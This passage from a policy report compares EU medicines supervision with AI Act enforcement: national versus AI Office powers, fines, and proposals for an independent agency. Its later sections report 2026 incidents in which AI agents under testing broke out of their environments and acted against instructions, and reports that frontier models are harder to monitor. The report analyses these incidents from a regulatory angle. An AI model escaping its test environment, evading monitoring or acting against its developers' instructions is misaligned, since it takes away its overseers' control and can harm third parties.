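| The model itself | Ask the Commission to use its powers (Article 88(2)) | None | Commission |

The authority is strongest in the first situation. Suppose the Polish authority finds that the hiring tool breaks the Act's rules and discriminates. It orders the Munich firm to fix or withdraw the tool, and the firm must correct it throughout the EU. If the firm doesn't comply in time, Poland can ban the tool provisionally and must notify the Commission and the other countries.

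They then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the ban as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If Germany objects, the Commission has six months from Poland's notification to decide. If it sides with Poland, every country must act. Otherwise, Poland must lift its ban. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

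This safeguard procedure would have helped in one respect with Mediator (benfluorex). Silence counts as agreement, so a country that bans an AI system doesn't have to persuade a working group first. But the procedure starts only when a country imposes a restriction. Italy merely expressed doubts about benfluorex, and Servier itself withdrew the drug from Spain and Italy, so neither event would have triggered a similar procedure. An AI provider that leaves one country may have to tell the authorities about a risk, but its departure does not start an EU review.

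More rarely, a high-risk system complies with every rule and is still dangerous. Article 82 lets a national authority demand changes in this case too. The Commission must then evaluate the national measure "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline.

If the AI Office supervises a chatbot, the Polish authority can only ask the Office to act. It sends the request through Poland's single point of contact and identifies the company, the facts and the rules it believes the company has broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it proceeds, it must tell Poland about major developments, but without confidential details.

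The office has up to four months to reply, though it could answer an urgent request the same day. But the deadline applies only to a statement of intent, and the investigation comes afterwards. If the same limit had applied to a request made on 15 March 2021 about the AstraZeneca vaccine, a reply on 15 July would have met it. PRAC, which was already examining the reports, gave a preliminary view in three days.

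Article 75a allows a simpler request. It requires only a "reason to suspect" a breach, rather than "well-founded and sufficient reasons". It does not list what the request must contain or set a deadline for an answer. An authority with three puzzling incidents might start with this request and switch to the formal route once it knows more.

Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to notify Poland before it restricts a system there, but it sets no minimum notice period and does not require Poland's consent. Even a day's warning could help employers or hospitals that depend on the system switch to something else.

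The Munich firm may not know why the American company's model ranks some applicants lower, and the American company may refuse to tell the Polish authority. Under Article 75(3), the authority can then ask the AI Office to obtain the information, provided it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get it directly. But the office passes on only what it considers relevant, so the authority can't search the files for something the office hasn't thought of. The article covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of no use before December 2027.

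National authorities are in their weakest position on the models themselves. Under Article 88(2), they can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to assist with their own tasks. The Commission has no deadline and, unlike with systems, no express duty to explain a refusal. National authorities should have a stronger position on models than on systems, because a flaw in a model can affect every product that companies have built on it, rather than just the users of one chatbot. Italy's warning about Mediator stalled in a similar situation, in which other authorities could discuss it for years without giving an answer.

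### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice used data protection law to take a frontier developer's chatbot off the Italian market. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages and had recently exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

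On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI gave users more information, introduced an age check, and let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. No other member state had banned it, but several opened inquiries, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them.

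Italy's ban on ChatGPT disrupted programmers' work, though apparently only briefly. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time, so many Italians probably got around the block.

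The second order achieved less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app was already gone from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open models and run them elsewhere. Other countries acted at different times. Berlin's data protection commissioner, for example, did not ask Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany until June.

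OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and was willing to negotiate, so a temporary order led to changes that also benefited users in other countries. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and a national order could do little more than make its app harder to get. A joint European order might have been more effective, since the company would have risked losing a much larger market.

Italy could not take either step under today's AI Act. OpenAI and DeepSeek each develop both their chatbot and the model behind it, so only the AI Office can act against them as providers of these systems. But the AI Act leaves data protection law intact. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU in January 2025, and while that remains true, each country's data protection authority can act against it. OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland in 2024, which made the Irish authority the lead for its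 data protection cases. In an emergency, the Garante could still impose measures on OpenAI for up to three months.

This gives governments an incentive to use whichever law lets them act quickly. A government that fears a chatbot is helping criminals, but can only send the AI Office a request, may look for a data protection violation instead. It might find one and even get the chatbot blocked. But its data protection authority would be judging a danger it has little expertise in, and the company could satisfy the order by rewriting its privacy notice.

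## Investigations and fines

A drug company can neglect its safety monitoring even when its medicines are safe. It may leave reports unread for years, and nobody outside the company will know until an inspector asks to see them. In the EU medicines system, national inspectors check this monitoring, and both the member states and the Commission can penalise companies for the failures inspectors find. For frontier models, the AI Act leaves both inspections and penalties to the Commission.

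### Who inspects drug companies and who can fine them

National inspectors visit a company's offices, read its records and check whether staff do what the company's master file describes. The EMA coordinates these visits across Europe, and its main committee can ask for an inspection connected with a particular centrally authorised medicine. The company then usually proposes corrections and carries them out, and the inspectors may return to check, according to a British Court of Appeal judgment, *Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2015). If the company's monitoring breaks the rules, the national authority must let the company comment and must inform the other member states, the EMA and the Commission.

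Each member state sets its own penalties. In Britain, which was still in the EU at the time of that judgment, breaches of drug safety duties could be crimes. For centrally authorised medicines, the European Commission can also impose fines itself under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007* (2007), known as the Penalties Regulation. The amended version lists 28 duties, such as reporting suspected side effects and keeping the product information up to date. The Commission can act if a breach may have significant implications for public health, concerns more than one member state or otherwise affects the EU's interests.

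The EMA investigates first, either on its own initiative or at the request of the Commission or a member state. It can have national authorities carry out inspections, and it has 18 months to report. If it finds a breach, it asks the Commission to impose a penalty on the company. The Commission must prove that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must take account of any penalty that a member state has already imposed for the same facts.

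| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for each day the breach continues |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking one of the listed duties | 5% of annual EU turnover | 2.5% of average daily EU turnover |
| Withholding information from the investigators or misleading them | 0.5% of annual EU turnover | 0.5% of average daily EU turnover |

No company is publicly known to have paid such a fine. Bogaert (2012) noted in *EU Financial Penalties for Centrally Approved Medicinal Products in Europe* that the Commission had imposed none in the regulation's first five years. The first case began a month later.

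### Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports

During a routine inspection in 2012, the Swiss company Roche told the British medicines agency about some 80,000 unassessed reports from a programme that helped American patients with insurance and the supply of their medicines. Patients and doctors who contacted the programme sometimes mentioned health problems, and Roche had not checked whether it needed to report these to the European authorities as suspected side effects.

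The reports included 15,161 deaths, but the programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, and many of the patients were seriously ill. Nobody could know whether a medicine had contributed to a death until somebody read the reports. According to the EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012), the inspectors also found problems with how Roche had handled around 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 cases from clinical trials. The EMA had no evidence at that point that the failures had harmed patients. It gave Roche until 27 June, less than a week after the announcement, to submit a revised plan for clearing the backlog.

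On 23 October 2012 the EMA opened an infringement procedure at the Commission's request, covering 19 centrally authorised medicines. A year later the British inspectors went back to Roche in Britain and also visited its subsidiary Genentech in the United States. By then the problem had grown to include another 1.2 million sets of data from Genentech's support programme, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. RAPS (2013), a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that regulators had found more unreported cases but would not withdraw any of the products.

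Roche challenged the second round of inspections in court, arguing that the British agency had not properly explained that it was gathering evidence for a case that could end in a heavy fine. Roche said that if it had known, it could have consulted lawyers and used its right not to incriminate itself. It also argued that the EMA had requested the information under the wrong provision. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in December 2015, as Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015) reports. The British judges could rule only on the British agency's actions, because only the EU courts can decide whether the EMA has acted lawfully.

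The dates in EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* show where the time went:

| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| EMA's first inquiry | 23 October 2012 to 14 April 2014 | Almost 18 months |
| Commission examines the report | April 2014 to July 2015 | About 15 months |
| EMA's further inquiry | July 2015 to 1 July 2016 | About a year |
| Commission examines the final report | July 2016 to 15 December 2017 | Over 17 months |

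The procedure took more than five years, although the authorities broadly kept to the legal time limits. The first report was finished about nine days before the EMA's deadline. The Commission has 18 months to send formal objections or explain why it hasn't, and it took nearly that long to decide to close the case.

Roche could have been fined up to $685 million, but it paid no fine because the Commission never sent it formal objections. The company had accepted all the inspectors' findings, corrected the failures and promised lasting improvements. PRAC had also assessed the safety reports that Roche submitted between May 2013 and January 2016 and found no reason to change the terms of any authorisation. The Commission concluded that patients were not at risk.

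### The criminal trials over Mediator

The Commission could not have fined Servier over Mediator under the Penalties Regulation, because the drug had only national authorisations. French prosecutors brought the company to trial, along with the French medicines agency, which had left the drug on the market for years after the first warnings.

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception, manslaughter and causing unintentional injuries, and fined it €2.7 million. It gave the company's former second-in-command, Jean-Philippe Seta, a four-year suspended sentence. The court also convicted the medicines agency for its part in the deaths and injuries and fined it €303,000. The agency did not appeal.

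Servier and the prosecutors both appealed. In December 2023 the Paris appeal court also found the company guilty of fraud, of which the first court had acquitted it. The appeal court raised the fine to about €9.2 million, ordered Servier to repay more than €415 million to the health insurers that had paid for Mediator, and required Seta to serve one year of his four-year sentence with an electronic tag. Servier announced a further appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. The company's founder, Jacques Servier, had died in 2014, five years before the first trial began.

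### What would deter a company

The two cases suggest that a high maximum fine does little on its own to deter neglect. If a company could save €50 million by neglecting its safety monitoring and expected a one in ten chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed €500 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. If the company thought the chance was close to zero, even a much higher maximum would make little difference.

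Although Roche avoided a fine, it had to work through a huge backlog, rebuild its monitoring and face years of inspections and bad publicity. *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, welcomed the outcome as a sign that the Commission wants companies to comply more than it wants to punish them. Leniency can encourage a company to admit its mistakes once inspectors arrive, but the company has less reason to look for them beforehand if fixing them after an inspection is enough to avoid any fine. The reports turned out not to change what regulators thought of the medicines, but Roche could not have known that before the reports were assessed. A small fine, reduced for cooperation, would have shown other companies that fixing mistakes after an inspection is not enough.

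Servier's criminal fine was also small, roughly 0.2% of annual sales of about €5 billion. The repayment to the insurers was 45 times as large and probably a far greater deterrent. A prison sentence also affects an executive personally, unlike a company fine. The main weakness of the French proceedings was their slowness, because a manager who expects to retire before the ruling may not worry much about it. The appeal court ruled 14 years after the drug left the market and 24 years after the first French report of damaged heart valves.

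The conviction of the French agency has no ready equivalent for frontier AI. If the Commission ignored warnings about a model for ten years, people harmed by it could seek damages in the EU courts, but a national criminal court could hardly put the Commission on trial. Its officials have immunity for their official acts unless the Commission waives it.

### The Commission's powers over models

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly forceful powers over developers of general-purpose models, starting with an optional, informal "structured dialogue".

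| Power | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | They are necessary to assess whether the developer follows the Act |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk |
| Demand that the developer comply with its basic duties (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate |
| Demand measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
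| Demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to go through all of these in order. It can fine a company for giving false answers even if it has not tested the company's model. Only the measures against a systemic risk expressly require an evaluation first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model, including its source code, as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

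A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. The same limits apply to a developer that refuses access to its model, withholds information or ignores a demand to restrict the model.

The AI Act's 3% maximum applies to worldwide turnover, while the 5% in the Penalties Regulation applies only to turnover in the EU. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it in the EU, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €600 million and the Penalties Regulation up to €250 million. The maximum under the Penalties Regulation is higher only for a company that makes more than 60% of its sales in the EU.

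### Inspectors and judges in cases about AI systems

The 2026 omnibus gave the AI Office a second set of powers, in Articles 75a to 75d, over the AI systems it supervises, such as a model developer's own chatbot. These powers resemble those of a national market surveillance authority and in some ways go further than the Office's powers over models.

| | Models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
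| Inspections | No express power to enter premises | Remote or on site |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Recovery of the office's costs | No express power | In full, where a company has broken the rules |
| Publication of decisions | The Act does not require it | Required, with the company's name and any penalty |

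EU product safety law, which the new articles refer to, lets inspectors buy products under a false identity and take them apart to see how they work. For a chatbot, this presumably means the AI Office could open an ordinary account without identifying itself.

If the AI Office wants to inspect OpenAI's Dublin office because it suspects that ChatGPT uses a banned manipulation technique, it must first inform the Irish market surveillance authority. It must also apply for a judge's permission if Irish law requires it. The judge checks that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it would be. But the judge can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, and only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful. EU competition law has divided the work between national and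 European judges in much the same way for over twenty years.

The AI Office could also ask the Irish authority to carry out the inspection on its behalf. The authority could refuse, since Article 75a says only that a national authority "may" help. If it agreed, its officials would use their powers under Irish law. Judging by the Roche litigation, OpenAI might then challenge the officials' conduct in an Irish court and the AI Office's decision in Luxembourg, and both cases could depend on what the inspectors told the company when they arrived. It would be sensible for the AI Office and the national authorities to agree on a standard explanation for inspectors to give companies before the first joint inspection takes place.

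Remote inspections, and orders to preserve data and explain how a system works, will probably be more useful to the AI Office than visits to European branches. A developer's Dublin office may house lawyers and sales staff, while the engineers and records are in San Francisco. The British inspectors who visited Genentech had leverage because a drug company needs an authorisation to sell in Europe and risks a great deal by turning inspectors away. The AI Office lacks this leverage because AI developers need no such authorisation.

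Article 75b allows the AI Office to end an investigation by accepting a company's promises, much as the Commission did with Roche, but on stricter terms. The promises become legally binding, the company can be fined for breaking them, and the office can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text also requires the office to publish its decision, whereas the inspection findings about Roche stayed largely confidential. Publication would let other companies see what had gone wrong and what their competitor had agreed to change.

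National authorities themselves investigate and fine the companies they supervise, such as the Munich firm with the hiring tool. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits. If the firm had a turnover of €20 million and broke the rules for high-risk systems, it could be fined up to €600,000, not €15 million. The German, Polish and Spanish authorities could each open a case against it, so they would need to coordinate to avoid punishing it three times for the same fault.

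### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he says he found the office's earlier approach very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

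The office called each letter a "simple request for information". Under Article 75a, which covers systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests differently, and the developer must supply what the Commission asks for. A developer that ignored the August letter because it was called a simple request would have taken a considerable risk.

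In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies test their models in environments the models can't escape. That month Virkkunen also met the scientific panel, whose experts feared that many incidents go unreported, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

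The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter the same month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to ensure the Commission was ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

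On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Two days later Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Neither company has so far been formally found to have broken the Act.

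The Commission has moved at a respectable pace so far. It was close to opening a case just over four months after the two companies disclosed the break-ins. In the Roche case, about five months passed between the inspection report and the start of the EU procedure. The Roche case slowed down after that, and the AI Act sets no overall deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the break-ins in July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine them, which may cause a legal problem. For breaches that began before it entered into force, the Penalties Regulation expressly allowed fines only for the part that took place afterwards. The companies could argue that the same rule should apply to them. The Commission could reply that their duties had existed since August 2025 for new models, or that poor security and risk assessment continued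 after 2 August 2026. The second reply is safer because it does not require a fine for anything that ended before the Commission had the power to impose one.

### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

The larger dispute is whether the Act applies to these break-ins, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model or system goes on the market or into service. According to the Euronews report summarised by Bot Mutiny, the models involved were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" at that stage. He thought the legislators had never imagined such escapes, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

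A Commission official agreed with part of this, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example, since it also affected customers in the EU.

The wording mostly favours Scannell. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. A company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to collect data, and an accident hardly fits that definition. The comparison with a virus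 also has a weakness, because laws on dangerous viruses regulate what happens inside the laboratory, before anything escapes, and the official said that the Commission would leave that phase alone.

The Commission has stronger arguments about models that the companies sell. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover tests of a model already available in the EU. The answers to the Commission's requests should show whether any of the models involved were available there when they were tested. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own daily work may also find it hard to call this testing. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but this is difficult to claim for a commercial product.

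The Commission could also treat a break-in as evidence about a model that the company released later. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks of the models they put on the market. If an agent broke out during testing and the company then released the model without properly examining why, the inadequate assessment would be the breach, and the exemption would not matter. People familiar with the Commission's preparations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's strongest case, but it works only for models that reach the market, and an agent that a company never intends to release could do just as much damage.

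Medicines law has no comparable gap. A company needs permission to test a new drug on people in the EU, and it must report unexpected serious reactions during the trial. Legislators understandably exempted AI research, since most of it endangers nobody and a small university team could not cope with the paperwork. Those reasons are much weaker for a company running thousands of agents with hacking skills on internet-connected computers.

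Even if the courts side with the companies, internal testing must still comply with other EU law under Article 2(8). A data protection authority could investigate if an agent copied personal data, and national police could investigate a break-in as a crime. But hacking offences generally require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company intended what its agent did against instructions.

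## Other ways to divide supervision, and the proposals for AI

The EU also divides supervision between two levels in data protection and banking. In data protection, one national authority leads each cross-border case on behalf of the others. In banking, a central supervisor oversees the largest banks, working in teams with national staff. Several proposals for AI borrow from these systems.

An arrangement for supervising frontier models has to work in an emergency as well as on an ordinary day. It therefore matters whether the supervisor can access the model, see evidence from all countries together and act within days, and whether a second authority can correct its mistakes.

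### Data protection: one country leads

When a company handles personal data across the EU, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment leads investigations into it. If a woman in Madrid complains to the Spanish authority about Facebook, the Irish Data Protection Commission investigates, because Facebook's owner, Meta, runs its European business from Dublin. The Irish authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority of its members, and the Irish authority must follow the ruling.

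In 2025 authorities registered 414 cross-border cases, according to the EDPB. They also started 1,299 procedures under the lead-authority rules, of which 572 led to final decisions. Cases against the largest technology companies are harder, partly because so many of them end up in Ireland, where Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European base. Ireland has just over 1% of the EU's population.

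On 25 May 2018, the day the data protection rules took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Ireland didn't finish its draft decision on Facebook until October 2021. The draft accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a fine of at most €36 million. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled Ireland, which then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The other authorities had corrected Ireland's draft, but the procedure took more than four and a half years. The board also told Ireland to investigate further. Ireland challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025.

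*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites a figure from Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, that the Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Schrems has fought that authority for years, and some complaints end without a decision because the company has given the person what they wanted. Ireland has also imposed some of the largest data protection fines in Europe, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, although its draft decision in that case contained no fine and it added one only because the EDPB told it to.

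A new regulation should speed up these cases. Authorities will normally have 15 months for an investigation, or 12 in simple cases, with up to 12 more for complex ones, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so they can disagree before it has spent years on a draft. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) says the rules apply from 2 April 2027, and another firm, Matheson, says they cover only cases that begin after that date.

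Even in 15 months, a developer may replace a frontier model several times. If AI followed the same rule, Ireland would lead the supervision of OpenAI, and the other 26 countries would depend on how quickly the Irish regulator worked.

### Banking: joint teams under the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's significant banks since November 2014. A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they are at least €5 billion and exceed a fifth of its country's GDP. It can also qualify by doing a lot of cross-border business, receiving aid from the euro area's rescue fund, or being one of the three most important banks in its country. The ECB supervises about 110 banks, which hold more than 80% of the sector's assets. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over any of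 them when necessary to keep standards consistent. The AI Office has no similar power to take over the Munich firm's hiring-tool case.

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team. For a bank with its head office in Madrid and a large subsidiary in Lisbon, the team would include staff from the ECB and from the Spanish and Portuguese authorities. An ECB official, usually from outside the bank's home country, coordinates the team. Coordinators change every few years so that they don't become too close to the bank. The team sends its proposals to a supervisory board on which the national authorities have seats. The board's decision stands unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within a period of up to ten working days, or up to 48 hours in an emergency.

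The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that the ECB depended heavily on national staff and had too little control over their numbers and skills. National supervisors led most inspections at the banks, often in their own country. In 2023 the auditors found that the ECB had not been tough enough on banks that repeatedly managed their credit risk badly. The think tank CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) adds that supervisors' habits still differ between countries, though it expects joint work to reduce these differences.

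Joint teams for frontier AI would let officials from several countries see the same evidence about a developer at the same time, but they would take scarce specialists away from national authorities. The ECB can also threaten to withdraw a bank's licence, a means of pressure the AI Office lacks.

### Inside the Commission or outside it

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways to organise AI supervision at EU level. The Commission could do the work itself, which would give it the most control. A separate agency could do it more independently. A Commission department could also share the work with one or more agencies. They preferred this hybrid because it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two.

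The EU chose something close to the first option. The AI Office belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, whose management plan shapes the office's priorities and resources. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency" because it has many of an agency's tasks without the legal independence. Novelli and colleagues warned that outsiders may struggle to see how the office's advice influences the Commission's decisions, which would make those decisions harder to challenge. They also thought the office might need more autonomy if it became responsible for more laws. The 2026 omnibus later gave the office more products to supervise but left it inside the Commission.

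### Can the Commission both promote and police AI?

The decision that created the AI Office also makes it responsible for supporting the rapid development and use of trustworthy AI and for strengthening European competitiveness. An official might therefore hesitate to restrict a model that European companies have just started to use.

Trade policy creates a second conflict. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warns in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) that the Commission could go easy on American companies for fear of retaliation, or be too harsh on them in order to help European rivals. Bruegel notes that the Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 under American pressure. Zenner and Koomen say that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine on Google in early 2026, after officials had prepared it.

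These examples come from other fields, and Bruegel acknowledges that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had misapplied its new digital laws. But improper leniency is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know about cases that officials decided not to open.

The Commission's record in competition law is the best reply to these worries. It has long policed companies while promoting European industry. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld two of its toughest decisions, a €2.4 billion fine on Google and an order for Ireland to recover €13 billion in tax from Apple. Enforcement staff can also tell colleagues who draft new laws what isn't working, which is useful while the AI rules are still changing. Zenner and Koomen doubt that this closeness helps much in practice, since the AI Office and the teams for other digital laws have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes.

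The Commission built up its record in competition law over decades, with the courts checking its decisions. The AI Office has no such record yet, so competition law doesn't settle the matter. In their opinion on the omnibus, the data protection authorities asked for stronger guarantees of the Office's independence, according to MediaLaws' *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

A smaller reform would be for the Commission to move AI enforcement out of the department that promotes AI, as it moved responsibility for medicines from its industry department to its health department in 2010. This wouldn't protect enforcement officials from a Commission president worried about American tariffs, but they would no longer share a department head with colleagues whose job is to increase the use of AI.

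### Leaving frontier AI with the AI Office

The European Commission wanted more central supervision to improve coherence and reduce the staff needed, but even its omnibus proposal left national authorities to supervise most products that other firms build on a frontier model.

Bruegel favours an independent enforcer for the Digital Services Act but would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now. It argues that the AI rules are changing too quickly and that an agency would take expertise away from the people who write them. The AI Act's original proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

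Others want better coordination within the Commission. Ryan, Kartte and Kuzev, in *Creating the Space for Competitive and Resilient Digital Europe*, propose a taskforce of chief enforcement officers who would use all the digital laws together. The taskforce could start quickly because it needs no new legislation, but it would answer to the same politicians.

Some governments think centralisation has gone too far. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and others argued it would weaken national regulators. Governments also weakened a possible safeguard against inaction during the negotiations. One draft required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but the next only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe. A strict duty could have overwhelmed a small office with minor cases, but lawmakers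 could have limited the duty to serious risks.

The office also has critics who want it to do more. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That was about two months after the office's enforcement powers took effect, which is early to judge enforcement.

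### An independent agency

In 2023, before the AI Act was adopted, members of the European Parliament proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, money and staff, according to PYMNTS. DIGITAL SME, a small-business association, backed the plan in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The final Act put the office inside the Commission instead, but it requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether a separate agency is necessary.

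Zenner and Koomen have published the most detailed recent plan. Zenner runs Voss's parliamentary office (Euronews, 2026). They would turn HaDEA, which manages EU health and digital programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency for AI, large platforms and some data protection cases. The Commission would still decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The agency would investigate and fine companies, while joint teams with national staff would supervise them day to day.

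The agency would have 450 to 500 staff. About 140 of them would work on AI models and data processing, more than three times the number in the AI Office's safety unit. About 350 would come from the Commission's enforcement teams, but that includes posts the Commission has planned but not yet filled, so the new agency could inherit the same shortage. Fees from the supervised companies would help pay for the agency, which would make it harder for politicians to pressure it by cutting its budget.

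CERRE proposes a similar agency, modelled partly on banking. National regulators would take part in its decisions and supervise smaller firms themselves. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind the report, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. Large companies have an interest in the idea, whatever its merits, because they could benefit from dealing with one predictable regulator.

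Bruegel uses game theory to explain how an agency's independence could weaken foreign threats. Suppose enforcing a rule against an American company is worth 2 to the EU and costs the US 1, and a trade war costs each side 5. If the US credibly threatens tariffs, the Commission gives in, because the EU would end up with −3 by enforcing the rule and 0 by giving in. An independent agency would enforce the rule anyway. The US would then lose 1 by accepting the decision and 6 by retaliating, so it would have little reason to carry out its threat.

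The model leaves out other forms of pressure. The US could push European governments to change the law, or push the Commission not to put a particular AI model in the systemic-risk class. The Act limits the second possibility by presuming that any AI model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in that class. Independence also has to exist in practice. Bruegel cites research on competition authorities finding that independence improved enforcement, but that the benefit disappeared where governments kept some control.

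CERRE and Bruegel both consider such an agency possible without changing the EU treaties, though case law limits the powers it could hold. In the 1958 Meroni case, the Court of Justice ruled that EU bodies can't give outside agencies broad political discretion. A 2014 ruling on financial regulation relaxed this, and agencies may now exercise precisely defined powers that courts can review. Testing a model against published criteria would probably fit within these limits, but deciding how much risk society should accept from a model would be harder to justify.

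Delay is a more serious problem. Bruegel, like Zenner and Koomen, uses the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority as a model. That authority will need about four years to become fully operational, so a digital agency founded in 2028 might not be fully working until 2032. Bruegel also worries about unstable rules, to which Zenner and Koomen reply that the provisions that matter here will have applied for two years by 2028. But 2028 may still be too soon, because legislators have already rewritten the Act once and may have to revisit its research exemption after the break-ins of 2026.

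### A network of national institutes

Nobody appears to have published an equally detailed plan for supervising frontier models through national institutes. According to Uuk, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, but this is much less than giving each of them a defined job. Assigning two lead institutes to each risk, an idea borrowed from the medicines rapporteurs, would be one way to do that.

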